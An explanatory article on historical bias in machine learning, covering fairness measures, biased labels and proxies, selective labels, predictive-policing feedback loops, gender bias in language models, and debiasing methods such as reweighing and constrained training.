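# Historical bias in machine learning: can it be removed, or only managed?

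## What is historical bias, and how is unfairness between groups measured?

Historical bias in machine learning is inequality that a model learns from data about an unequal past, even if that data was sampled and measured perfectly. It arises wherever organisations use records of earlier cases to decide new ones, such as when banks score loan applicants, employers rank résumés, or welfare offices choose which claims to check. If the earlier cases reflect an unequal society, a model that reproduces them faithfully will also reproduce the inequality.

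Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Research on fairness in machine learning grew sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Among defendants who were not later rearrested, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The tool's developer answered that a high score was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements were correct, so the disagreement was about which measure of fairness to use. The choice also matters legally, because the groups in such disputes are usually defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal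 treatment.

### How a model learns from past records

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019, revised 2021), the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag use the example of a bank that holds records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the facts the bank knew about the person, such as income, occupation and debts. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the bank now wants to predict, repaid or not repaid. The bank might use 600 records for training, 100 for choosing between candidate models and 300 for a final test.

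A training program starts with a formula whose numerical settings are more or less arbitrary, compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adjusts the settings to reduce the total error, and repeats until the error stops falling. It treats every label as correct, because no step checks whether the label was right or deserved.

A trained model is a function. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses X for the features, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the model's prediction, which is needed because nobody knows Y when the decision is made. For decisions about people, the prediction is usually a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the outcome given the features. A threshold turns the score into an action. For example, a bank might lend to everyone who scores above 0.8 and refuse the rest. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the data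 do not determine it, and the choice depends on how bad they think it is to refuse a reliable borrower compared with lending to an unreliable one.

### Six sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework because they found the phrase "biased data" too broad to be useful. Its first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), lists six sources of harm. One is historical bias, which arises "even if the data is perfectly measured and sampled", when the world as it is or was leads a model to outcomes that people do not want. They call it "a normative concern with the state of the world". Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, so search results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but more data could not settle whether they were acceptable. Google changed its results to show more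 women.

The other five sources each arise at a step in building or using a model. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in Indian photographs. Measurement bias comes from recording a poor proxy for the thing of interest, such as arrests in place of crimes when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things, such as a blood test for diabetes whose typical levels vary by ethnicity and sex. Evaluation bias comes from testing on an unrepresentative group of people. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common collections of test faces, so a system could fail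 on them and still score well overall. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something it was not built for, as when judges use a score meant to predict reoffending to set the length of a sentence. The revised version of the framework adds a seventh source, learning bias, in which choices made during training, such as compressing a model to save space, reduce accuracy for the people with the least data.

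Suresh and Guttag use an invented example to show why the source of a bias matters. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability, and it rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more records of women, but the results don't change. His labels were ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates, so if the assessors underrated women, the new records contained the same bias. Suresh and Guttag class this failure as measurement bias, but they expect extra data to be equally ineffective against historical bias, because the problem in both cases is what the records contain, not how many there are.

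Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets and measured unfairness on unaltered test data. They deleted some or all members of the disadvantaged group to imitate under-representation, and switched a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable to imitate unfair labelling. They also varied the strength of the proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected characteristic. Deleting people did less harm than they expected from the literature, while bad labels combined with strong proxies did far more. The unaltered test labels include rearrests from the COMPAS data, which themselves reflect some unfair judgement, but this matters less for comparing two kinds of added damage than for judging a single model.

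### True records and unfair records

"Historical bias" is ordinarily used more loosely than Suresh and Guttag define it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), for example, defines it as the embedding of past inequities or systemic discrimination in datasets and algorithms. This definition covers both a profession that really was mostly male and a recruiter who marked capable women down. Distinguishing the two cases is useful because they call for different repairs.

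Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Societal bias remains when the data match the world but the world itself is objectionable. Rearrest figures, for example, are statistically biased because they overstate offending in groups that the police watch closely. Perfect measurement would remove that bias, but crime rates would still reflect unequal conditions, including decisions about what to define as a crime.

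Baumann describes a system that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their prospects of finding work. It gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Their prospects may well have been worse. If so, the scores were accurate, and the agency used an existing disadvantage as a reason to add to it.

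A biased label records an unfair past judgement instead of the quality it stands for, as when an assessor marks a capable woman "unsuitable". Her actual suitability could in principle be recovered by asking a better assessor or giving her a trial. When data accurately record an unequal world, there is no such fact to recover. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which presents a way to write assumptions about bias into a model as explicit rules, makes the point formally. Under measurement bias, a feature is wrong but the label is unaffected. Under historical bias, the features are skewed and the labels follow from them, so both would have been different in a fairer world. For example, a girl whose school taught no physics may score poorly in physics and then struggle in an engineering degree. Every entry in her file is correct, and adjusting it for the missing lessons would mean estimating how she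 would have done at another school, which nobody observed.

For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no data quality programme can cure historical bias, and that giving some records more weight than others embeds a judgement about how the world should have been. Its example is Amazon's recruiting model, which marked down résumés containing the word "women", but whether this is a case of historical bias is less certain than the principle. A file of past hires accurately records whom a company hired, but may still be wrong about who would have been good at the job. A single column of data can reflect both an unequal world and unfair judgements of it, and it is impossible to tell from the column alone how much of each it contains.

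### Two worldviews

The data cannot settle this, so anyone who builds a model has to make an assumption. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the two assumptions that most methods rely on, usually implicitly. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. For example, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire about it.

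One worldview, "what you see is what you get", takes the data at face value. It assumes that, for any two people, the gap between their true qualities and the gap between their measurements differ by no more than some small amount ε. The other, "we're all equal", assumes that in the construct space, where people's true qualities lie, the distance between any two groups' distributions of the relevant quality is smaller than some small ε. It allows individuals to differ by any amount and makes no claim about the measurements.

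The assumption determines which method is fair. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the measurements are sound, treating people alike when they measure alike gives fair decisions. They also prove that a rule that gives groups equal outcomes does not discriminate if the groups are equal in the relevant quality. But if the groups really do differ, equal outcomes leave members of the better-qualified group with worse decisions than less qualified people elsewhere. Relying on distorted measurements, meanwhile, carries the distortion into the decisions. Both assumptions can also be false at once, since a distorted measurement can exaggerate a real difference. Friedler and colleagues concede this, and say that people tend to assume equality in practice because they know so little about the construct space.

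Some of the disagreement is about facts. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example in which the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, so that group's recorded reoffending rate is higher even if its true rate is not. Better evidence on offending could in theory show which worldview is right in this case, but researchers can rarely measure true reoffending.

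Other parts of the disagreement are moral, and perfect information would not settle them. "We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ today, but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the causes lay outside anyone's control. The quality of a neighbourhood school is the standard example. Two colleges can agree on every number in an applicant's file and still need to make different decisions, if one wants the highest achievers at the time of admission and the other wants the greatest potential at birth. Following the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues ask up to what point in a life institutions should level the playing field, and from when people should answer for their own choices.

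*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) introduces the term "life's bias" for unjust conditions that turn equal potential at birth into unequal abilities later on, and distinguishes it from measurement error. It concludes that life's bias does not always justify selecting from all groups at the same rate. A hospital hiring surgeons, for instance, has reason to care about present skill, even if applicants had unjustly unequal chances to acquire it.

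Lawmakers already make choices of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues point out that US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. The deletion reflects a view about how long a past failure should count against a person, since the entry was true and removing it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Whatever the worldview, comparing groups starts with a confusion matrix, a table that sets a model's predictions against the recorded outcomes. Suppose a welfare office scores 1,000 people from one group, flags everyone above a threshold for investigation, and then checks every claim, flagged or not. It finds errors in 100 claims, so the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome being predicted, is 10%.

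| | Claim has an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of the group does the model flag? | 150 ÷ 1,000 | 15% |
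| False positive rate | Among people with correct claims, what share does it flag? | 90 ÷ 900 | 10% |
| False negative rate | Among people with errors, what share does it miss? | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| False discovery rate | Among people it flags, what share had correct claims? | 90 ÷ 150 | 60% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 90 ÷ 1,000 | 9% |

The same 90 people account for the 10%, the 60% and the 9%. An official defending the system and a claimant attacking it could each quote a true figure.

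The office can use any of these measures to assess fairness by computing it for a second group and comparing the results. If 135 of 900 people with correct claims in another group were flagged, that group's false positive rate would be 15%, which is five percentage points higher than the first group's, or one and a half times as high. Equal selection rates are called statistical or demographic parity. Mitchell and colleagues interpret equal false positive rates as reflecting the viewpoint of the people a model judges. From that viewpoint, people who did nothing wrong should face the same risk of being flagged whichever group they belong to. Equal false discovery rates suit the decision-maker, who sees only the flagged files and wants a flag to mean the same thing in each group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has analysed several European welfare-fraud models, says the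 false positive share shows how the burden of wrongful investigation falls across whole groups. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can make all of these measures equal across groups at once.

In hiring, by contrast, being selected is a benefit, so the concern is a low selection rate. The error that harms an applicant is a false negative, where the model rejects a suitable person.

Calibration is a property of the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated when a given value corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. In the strict version that Mitchell and colleagues give, that probability also equals the score: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, where Y is the outcome, S the score and A the group. For example, 30% of the men and 30% of the women who score 0.3 should turn out to have an error in their claim. A threshold on a calibrated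 score can still flag one group far more often if more of its members score high. Calibration also tends to arise without special effort when there is enough representative, well-measured data, so reporting it doesn't show that a developer worked on fairness.

All these figures are less reliable than they look. Few offices check the claims they did not flag, so the bottom row of the matrix is usually guesswork. Error rates are also less stable for small groups. One more wrongful flag raises the false positive rate by about a tenth of a percentage point in a group with 900 correct claims, but by five points in a group with 20. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard audits of small subgroups, such as older women of one ethnicity, often report violations that are essentially noise, and argues for statistical tests that account for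 group size.

The most serious weakness of these measures is that all except the selection rate treat the recorded outcome as true. If 30 of the 60 "true positives" had filed correct claims that prejudiced investigators recorded as errors, the real number of wrongful flags would be 120. The false discovery rate would be 80% rather than 60%, and the false positive share 12% rather than 9%. The published table would still show the lower figures, so the biased labels would distort the test that should reveal the problem as well as the model itself.

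Debiasing means changing data, training or outputs to reduce unfair differences between groups, and it can therefore have different aims. The office could correct the record by finding those 30 people and relabelling them. This would remove the effect of the investigators' prejudice from the data but keep any real difference in error rates, such as one that arises because some claimants must fill in a complicated form in their second language. The office could instead equalise outcomes between groups, after deciding which line of the table to equalise and whether the groups' underlying differences should count. Or it could insist on zero harm, meaning that nobody is wrongly flagged, which would require either a perfect model or no flags. Whether bias in machine learning can be removed or only managed depends first on which of these aims "removing" refers to. The unfair difference that remains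 after debiasing is called residual bias.

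## How does a model turn an unequal past into unequal predictions?

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for the same kind of job. Half of each group was qualified, and the records show which half. Past managers hired all 500 qualified men but only 300 of the 500 qualified women, and no one else. They therefore hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The company now wants to train a model on these records to predict whom to hire. Real employers never measure qualification this cleanly, but the simplification makes it possible to trace the inequality from the records to the model's decisions.

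### Biased labels

The label in these records is "hired", and it is biased for 200 women who could have done the job as well as the men the managers hired. If the records include sex, the best-fitting scores are 1.0 for a qualified man, 0.6 for a qualified woman and 0 for anyone unqualified. If the company then hires everyone who scores 0.8 or more, every qualified man passes and every woman fails, although the managers hired three in five of the qualified women. The cutoff causes this wider gap, because the scores accurately estimate how often the managers hired people in each group.

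Errors in a label make a model's predictions unequal only if those errors affect one group more than another. If the managers had rejected a fifth of all qualified applicants at random, the model would give qualified men and women the same score, 0.8.

Biased labels are common because organisations often cannot observe what they want to predict. Besides the use of arrests in place of crimes, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of health programmes that look for the patients with the greatest needs but predict spending on care. The gap between label and reality can be large. The paper cites research in Seattle, where police concentrated in certain places and, as a result, arrested black people delivering drugs at a higher rate than white people doing the same. Other research it cites estimated actual speeding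 from mobile phone movements and found that drivers' chances of a ticket still varied between neighbourhoods.

### How a proxy restores a deleted characteristic

Deleting the column for sex would solve the problem if qualification were the only feature left. All 1,000 qualified applicants would then score 0.8, because managers hired 800 of them, and all would pass.

But real files contain other features. Suppose the records also show who belongs to a certain sports club, and that 90% of the men and 10% of the women are members, among qualified and unqualified applicants alike. Membership has nothing to do with the job, and the managers ignored it. The qualified applicants now divide as follows:

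| Qualified applicants | Men | Women | Past hires | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club members | 450 | 50 | 450 men + 30 women = 480 of 500 | 0.96 |
| Non-members | 50 | 450 | 50 men + 270 women = 320 of 500 | 0.64 |

A cutoff of 0.8 selects only the members. They include 90% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women, so the gap among the qualified grows from 40 points to 80. The company would have trouble noticing this because the model looks accurate, since managers had hired 480 of the 500 people it selects.

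Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, give a general formula for models that add up weighted features, which include the most common risk scores in bail decisions. Among people with the same true outcome, the average difference between two groups' scores is

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

where Γₖ is the difference between the groups on feature k and βₖ is the weight the model gives that feature. A feature adds nothing to the gap if the groups do not differ on it, or if the model ignores it. For qualified applicants in the example, Γ for club membership is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its weight is 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32, so men score about 0.26 higher on average. This is less than the 0.40 gap in the managers' own decisions. The cutoff is what widened it to 0.80, because it fell between the members' score and the non-members' score. At a cutoff of 0.6, every qualified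 applicant would have passed. A company with 1,000 vacancies could afford such a cutoff, but one with 500 would fill them all with club members.

Arnold and colleagues applied their formula to pretrial release in New York City. They compared black and white defendants who were equally likely to miss a court date or be rearrested if released. The black defendants were significantly more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Nearly all the inputs they examined, including this one, raised black defendants' scores, and a conventional model scored them 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than white defendants of equal risk. The true gap may be larger, because "equal risk" depends partly on rearrests, which overstate offending in closely policed groups.

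Proxies also undermine the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. In the hiring example, club membership helps the model predict the label, which is whether an applicant was hired, but makes it worse at predicting whether the applicant was qualified, which is what the label stands for. Among qualified applicants, adding club membership lowers the mean squared error (the average squared difference between score and outcome) from 0.160 to 0.134 when the outcome is "hired", but raises it from 0.040 to 0.066 when the outcome is "qualified".

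Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same effect in policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little influence on offending, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly give this person a higher chance of arrest, even though their chance of offending is lower. For models that are linear in the added feature, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving it out improves prediction of the true outcome if, given the other features, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. Applying this test requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which is usually missing. When they tried it on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a US county, they had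 to simulate who went on to offend.

### Outcomes that nobody could observe

A company that distrusted its managers' judgement could train its model on job performance instead. It would then have labels for the 800 people the managers hired but none for the 200 qualified women they rejected. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use the term selective labels for outcomes that are observable only because of an earlier human decision. Their standard example is bail, where nobody can learn whether a defendant would have returned to court unless the judge released them.

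*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a missing outcome sometimes exists but is hidden, and sometimes never occurs. A benefit claim can contain an error that nobody has looked for, so a welfare office could find more of the missing outcomes by checking more claims. A rejected job applicant never does the job, so there is no performance for the employer to check.

Treating a missing outcome as a negative one can create a difference where none existed. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, 100 of which contain errors. An office checks a random sample of 500 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the office records every unchecked claim as correct, its data will show error rates of 5% and 1%, and a model trained on that data will learn that the first district is five times as risky. If the office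 uses only the checked claims, it will find the true rate of 10% in both.

Dropping the unchecked cases works here because the office chose at random which cases to check. Investigators normally choose claims that look suspicious, and judges rely partly on impressions from the hearing that are not recorded in the file. Suppose judges release defendants with long criminal records only if a convincing relative offers to look after them. If those defendants do well, a model trained only on the files will underestimate the risk for everyone else with a long record.

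The same gap affects testing. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. In lending, researchers cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of algorithms for the whole pool of applicants. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), accuracy may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

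Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the difficulty by comparing judges who handle similar cases but release very different shares of defendants. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because those defendants' outcomes are known. The model ranks them by risk, and the method counts the riskiest as detained until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If the remaining defendants fail to appear less often than those the stricter judge released, the model's selection was better. Arnold and colleagues use the same variation between judges to estimate the average risk of all defendants, by extrapolating from lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. Both methods need some lenient decisions, so neither would work for a group from which an employer has never hired.

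### Feedback loops

Missing outcomes do more damage once the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Suppose the company uses the club-membership model, with its cutoff of 0.8, on another 2,000 similar applicants over a year, then retrains it on that year's decisions alone. The company hired every qualified member and nobody else, so the new scores are 1.0 for qualified members and 0 for everyone else. With the model trained on the old records, a cutoff of 0.6 would have let every qualified woman through. Lowering the cutoff no longer helps, because the new training data leaves out the 320 non-members whom managers once hired. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a mathematical case with a similar result. A decision-maker accepts only people with one favourable feature, all of whom turn out well, and retraining on those people alone pushes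 the model's setting to the highest value allowed.

The best-known studies of feedback concern predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol was one of the largest vendors. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, they found that it would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was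 about the same for both groups.

That result shows the algorithm repeating a pattern in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. They added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the additions in the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a loop can occur, but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

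Critics of the Oakland study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests, that people do not always take drugs at home, and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data included reports as well as arrests, and that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. She added that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. The study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. This is a good reason, but the choice limits the result, because victims report many burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby, so patrols should affect burglary records less than drug records.

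Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, calculate how much this difference matters. They represent the records as an urn of coloured balls, red for crime in area A and black for crime in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The model assumes officers find crime at its true rate in both areas, which is generous to the police.

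If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls in the urn is still random rather than settling at one half. It follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

Now let the crime rates be λ_A = 10% and λ_B = 11%. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give area A 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. But if the urn contains n_A red and n_B black balls, the probability that the next new ball is red is

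n_Aλ_A ÷ (n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B)

In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, red balls stand for area A. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the next new ball has a 47.6% chance of being red, so the share of red balls tends to fall below half. Once the share reaches 47.6%, the chance drops to 45.2%, and the share falls further. Ensign and colleagues prove that a one-point difference in crime eventually sends all the patrols to area B, with probability 1.

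The loop runs to this extreme only if the data consist entirely of crimes that officers discover. Residents report crimes from both areas wherever the officer is, and these reports keep the urn from reaching that extreme. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols, which is close to the right answer. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. Based on estimated drug use, the Oakland neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols it shared with the second-ranked neighbourhood. The urn model gave it 100% with discoveries alone, and the formula gives about 60% with reports included. PredPol's actual algorithm was less stable than the urn. Its predictions fluctuated wildly between simulated years, and adding many reports did not seem to fix this.

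Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discounting the crimes police discover in an area according to how often they patrol it. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police department should discard 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Alternatively, it can keep them all and weight each in inverse proportion to the area's patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. Crimes reported by residents need no such discount. Neither method requires changing the software. With the correction, PredPol's predictions over 300 simulated years varied around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

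Adjusting crime discoveries for the number of patrols in each area breaks the feedback loop but leaves biased labels in place. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports do not reflect true crime rates, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. If officers in one area make arrests for behaviour that officers elsewhere ignore, the adjustment will not remove the difference. It also requires some patrols in every area, because there are no discoveries to reweight where police never go.

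There is less evidence from real deployments. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, reported that few independent reviews existed by then because vendors had not released their raw data. Baumann summarises the investigation as finding that PredPol disproportionately targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, police made more arrests at the locations the algorithm picked, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. This counts against the idea that patrols simply generate arrests, although the crime rate used for the comparison also depends on what people report and police record.

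### How text carries historical bias

A language model can learn the same inequalities without any record of who was hired or arrested. It is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so the label is the word the writer used. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" in 80 of 100 passages, the probability that best fits the text is 0.8. A program that always chose the most likely word would write "he" every time, for the same reason that a cutoff widened the gap in hiring. Most programs avoid this by choosing words at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

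Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, traced gender bias from training data to output in OLMo, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They counted how often the training data linked men and women to different occupations and compared those counts with what the model wrote. The patterns in the data and the output correlated strongly, but the model under-represented women in every occupation compared with the training data.

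These associations persist when people use a model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares the occupational stereotypes in Meta's Llama 3 8B model with those in its answers to prompts. The correlation was at least 0.97, even with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, which weakened the stereotypes but did not reverse them. The stereotypes matched the majority sex in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2017. To that extent, the model had learned something true about an unequal labour market, which is historical bias in the strict sense.

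Text can also be less accurate than a personnel file. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined about 1.4 million online images and videos in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025). Women appeared younger than men across occupations, with the largest gap in well-paid and prestigious ones, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Nine language models trained on internet text contained the same false association. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more closely associated with men were also more closely associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

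The researchers then had ChatGPT write and assess résumés. Across nearly 40,000 résumés, it made women 1.6 years younger than men on average and gave them less work experience, according to Dylan Walsh of the University of California, Berkeley. It also rated older male applicants as better qualified. An employer that uses ChatGPT in hiring could therefore introduce a bias that its own hiring records do not contain.

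The link between text and output is not always this direct. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3 through successive stages of training. The base model, trained only to predict text, was fine-tuned on sample answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. At each stage, they asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman rose with every stage, ending at 3.14 times those of the base model. That increase would turn an even split into about 76% women.

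By the end of training, the model assigned a higher share of women to most occupations than the US workforce has, except in heavily male ones. But its occupational stereotypes persisted, since a model can raise the share of women in every job and still treat some jobs as more female than others. The fine-tuning data do not explain the shift toward women, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and their mentions of most of the 15 occupations referred mainly to men. Word counts in training data are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after several further stages of training.

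### When a model reduces an old inequality

A model can also be fairer than the decisions it learned from. In the hiring example, this happened when the company deleted sex and had no proxy in the file, and when it kept club membership but set the cutoff at 0.6. In both cases the managers' prejudice lowered some scores, but not enough to change who passed. A model learns only the habits of past decision-makers that correlate with the features in its data. If one manager was harsher on Fridays, or disliked an accent that no file records, averaging over thousands of decisions will largely remove the effect.

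Changing the label can help more. A judge's decision to detain someone may reflect prejudice, but the judge does not decide whether a released defendant returns to court. A model that predicts the return to court can therefore avoid some of the prejudice in past detention decisions, provided that someone deals with the missing outcomes for detained defendants. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, who used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to do this. They found that algorithms could reduce racial disparities in pretrial release and also predict more accurately than the judges. Systems in actual use have had mixed effects on both disparities and accuracy. People made decisions alongside the algorithm, so the results depended on when they followed its advice as well as on the quality of its predictions.

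## Can the bias be removed by correcting the data or the model?

A developer can try to remove bias by changing the records before training, restricting the model during training, adjusting its decisions afterwards, or training it to predict something else. Each approach has worked in some tests, and researchers have proved that some can recover the decisions an accurate record would have produced. But these successes rely on facts that the biased record does not contain, such as how often past managers turned down people they should have hired.

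### Reweighing the records

In the hiring example, managers hired all 500 qualified men, 300 of the 500 qualified women, and nobody else. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) consider a similar case, in which an employment bureau's records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. They measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' selection rates, which is 20 percentage points in the hiring example. They test several ways of altering the training data to remove it. One deletes the protected characteristic and the features most closely correlated with it. Another, called massaging, switches some people's labels. A third, reweighing, keeps the labels but makes some records count more than others during training. Amsterdam later used reweighing in a model for investigating welfare claims.

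The weight for a person in group a with label y is

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(A = a, Y = y)

Holistic AI, whose software includes the method, describes the weight in its documentation as an expected probability divided by an observed one. The expected probability is what the probability would be if group and label were unrelated. Half of the 2,000 applicants are men, and managers hired 40% of all applicants, so hired men would then make up 20% of the record. They actually make up 25%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8.

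| Group and decision | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Men, rejected | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Women, hired | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Women, rejected | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group is hired, so by Kamiran and Calders' measure the discrimination is gone, but much of it remains among qualified applicants. Every qualified man still counts as hired. The 300 qualified women whom managers hired now count as 400, and the 200 they rejected count as about 171, so the weighted hiring rate for qualified women is 400 ÷ 571, or 70%. A model given each applicant's sex would score qualified men at 1.0 and qualified women at 0.7, up from 0.6 without the weights, so a cutoff of 0.8 would still reject every woman.

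Deleting sex from the data doesn't help if the data still includes club membership. Reweighing raises the score of qualified non-members from 0.64 to 0.72 and leaves members at 0.96, so the same cutoff still selects only members.

Reweighing doesn't fully remove the bias here because it gives all 700 rejected women the same weight, even though the managers were right to reject 500 of them and wrong to reject 200.

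The company could do better if it knew that managers had accepted only 60% of qualified women. A woman's chance of having been hired equals her chance of being qualified multiplied by 0.6, so dividing her score by 0.6 removes the effect of the managers' prejudice. Qualified women then score 1.0 and unqualified women 0, the same as the men.

This repair is exact only if the company uses the correct acceptance rate for qualified women. If it believed that managers had accepted 80% of them, it would raise their score only to 0.75, and all of them would still miss the cutoff. The rate also has to be the same for all qualified women. Suppose half of them were mothers, and managers accepted 30% of the mothers and 90% of the others. The average would still be 60%, but if the file showed who had children, the mothers' corrected score would be only 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. To estimate the rates, the company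 could ask independent assessors to review a random sample of rejected applications, provided the assessors did not share the managers' prejudice.

### Constraints during training

Reweighing fixes the weights before training and does not check how the resulting model behaves. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build that check into the training. They look for the most accurate model among those that satisfy a chosen fairness constraint. For equal selection rates, the problem is to

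minimise err(Q) subject to |P(selected | A = a) − P(selected)| ≤ ε for every group a

where Q is a model, or a random mixture of several models, err(Q) is its error rate, and ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. They solve this by putting a price on each violation:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ(γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

Here γₖ(Q) is the gap that constraint k measures, cₖ is the largest gap allowed, and λₖ is the penalty for exceeding that limit. The procedure trains a model with the current penalties, raises the penalty for any constraint the model violates, and trains again. After enough rounds, the average of these models comes close to the most accurate model that meets the constraints.

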